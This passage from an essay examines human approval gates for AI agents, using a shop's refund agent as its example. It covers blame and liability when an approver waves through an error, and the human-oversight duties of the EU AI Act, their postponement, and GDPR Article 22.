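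Elish also gives a counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the error, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. An approver is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because the bad request was on his screen and the log immediately identifies him. But Elish studied a handful of famous accidents, and she examined public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. An $8 refund won't get press coverage, though the finance manager's employer may still blame him for it.

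**Others made the decisions that mattered.** Elish's best illustration is the certification of autopilots, which she covers when discussing the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. An autopilot meets the certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed by that standard. A company could easily judge its gate the same way, as working whenever a request appeared and somebody answered. The shop would then never ask why the request left out the finance team's repayments.

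The charge is true of the clerk who had 20 seconds, but mostly false of the manager who had time to read the list and chose not to. It therefore applies to gates that give the approver too little time, information or power, as many existing gates probably do.

### In defence of gates

Even a gate that misses many errors creates a record, gives someone the right to refuse, and slows the system down. But whether any of this helps the approver depends on the details.

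A log of names and times mainly helps people find someone to blame. It becomes fairer if it also records what the approver saw, how long he had, how many other requests were waiting and who set the pace. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it, so if the shop wants written reasons, it should ask for them when the finance manager approves as well as when he refuses. The pause gives the approver a reason and a chance to check the payment before the money leaves, but he still has to check it.

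Defenders can also argue that a low catch rate is a reason to improve the gate. Green replies that if officials trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, they should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He is surely right about a planner that is wrong half the time. But if a planner is wrong once in 200 proposals and those errors occasionally do serious harm, a gate can be worth having even though further improvement is slow.

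The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green would keep human oversight, but he wants a government agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before using it. A private company has no electorate to consult, but it could apply the same standard of evidence by testing its approvers with planted errors before relying on them. The remaining disagreement is over whether an organisation must show that its approvers catch errors, as Green wants, or can assume that they do, as most of the policies he surveyed did.

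### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields covered. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which supplies the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Under the European Commission's *Article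 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

These duties match the four conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Closest rule in the AI Act | The approver it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to override and stop; authority | The expert whose refusals never stand |
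| Epistemic access | Understanding and interpretation; competence and training | The clerk with 20 seconds |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias; support | Anyone late in a long day of requests |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | The manager with the bonus |

The clerk could argue that "support" includes enough time, but neither article mentions time. Awareness is also a modest aim, given the evidence that people defer to automation even after a warning. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list in Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but not its input. This gap affects the finance manager, who needed to know which records the planner hadn't read.

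Article 14 doesn't generally require an approval gate. Oversight on the loop, where a person watches the system and can override or stop it, may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This resembles the independent double-check that nurses rarely carried out. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

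It is also unclear how anyone would prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives "effective" oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle. It is harder for an inspector to check whether an overseer would press a stop button in time than to check that the button works. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to define effectiveness.

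The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in the listed fields. It also postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until December 2027, neither article binds a company that uses an AI agent.

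Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts significant decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". Green argues that, read literally, this lets an organisation escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Regulators have tried to close that loophole, and he cites 2018 guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, and 2020 guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office. By his account, both warn that an algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often.

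An approver who rubber-stamps everything may not protect the company. But neither the approval rate nor the share of decisions on which people agree shows whether approvers catch errors. A company would have better evidence of real involvement if it could show that its approvers refuse wrong proposals.

### Which agents fall outside these rules

The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunding delivery charges isn't among the listed uses. Most coding agents probably aren't high-risk either, even those that could delete a production database, since the category depends largely on what a system is for. If the shop used an agent to rank job applicants, the oversight duties would apply once they take effect.

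The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Someone whose agent tidies a private inbox therefore doesn't have to appoint a competent person to oversee it. Systems released under free and open-source licences are generally exempt too, unless they are high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover most agent actions, because paying a supplier or changing a program is rarely a significant decision about a person.

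One of the Act's duties does apply to ordinary business uses. The Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council softened this in July, and companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI. If the shop were in the EU, it would have to do this for its finance manager.

### Who answers for an approved error?

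Suppose the finance manager approved all 412 refunds, and the shop lost $248. Four parties had some part in it:

| Party | What they could have changed | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Requester (head of support) | The instructions to the planner | Probably not that finance had repaid anyone |
| Approver (finance manager) | The decision to pay | That his own team had repaid thirty-one customers |
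| Employer (the shop) | The records in the request and the time to read it | That finance kept its own list of repayments |
| Developer of the planner | How the planner reports what it hasn't checked | Nothing about this shop's repayments |

Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same thing, provided each had the power, knowledge and self-control. The finance manager and whoever designed the shop's approval process both qualify. The head of support and the developer are less responsible. If the manager had been given only 20 seconds to decide, most of his responsibility would pass to the person who set the limit. If the software had paid a different list from the one he approved, whoever built or configured it would be at fault.

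Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their account as a blueprint for the law. The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, and its fines apply to "operators", a term that covers the businesses and bodies that supply or use AI systems but not an employee who clicks "Approve". Contracts, employment law and national liability law, rather than the Act's oversight rules, determine who compensates a customer and whether the shop can recover its loss from the finance manager or the developer. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes their staff make at work, so a wronged customer would normally seek compensation from the shop.

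Legislators can also choose to make the person at the controls responsible. US aviation rules make pilots legally responsible for a flight even while software is flying the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). This is easier to defend for pilots, who have long training and real authority over the aircraft, than for a clerk with a queue of requests. Developers have often been held less responsible. Elish cites a 1996 article by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that lists owning software without being liable for it among the barriers to accountability in computing.

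No court ruling or official guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle which of the four must bear the loss when a person approves an error at an AI agent's approval gate. The amended AI Act directs the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. Those guidelines may clarify what effective oversight means, but they are unlikely to cover how a loss is divided between an employer and its software supplier. Until the question is settled, the shop can resolve part of it by writing down which mistakes it expects the finance manager to catch and making sure each request shows him what he needs to catch them.
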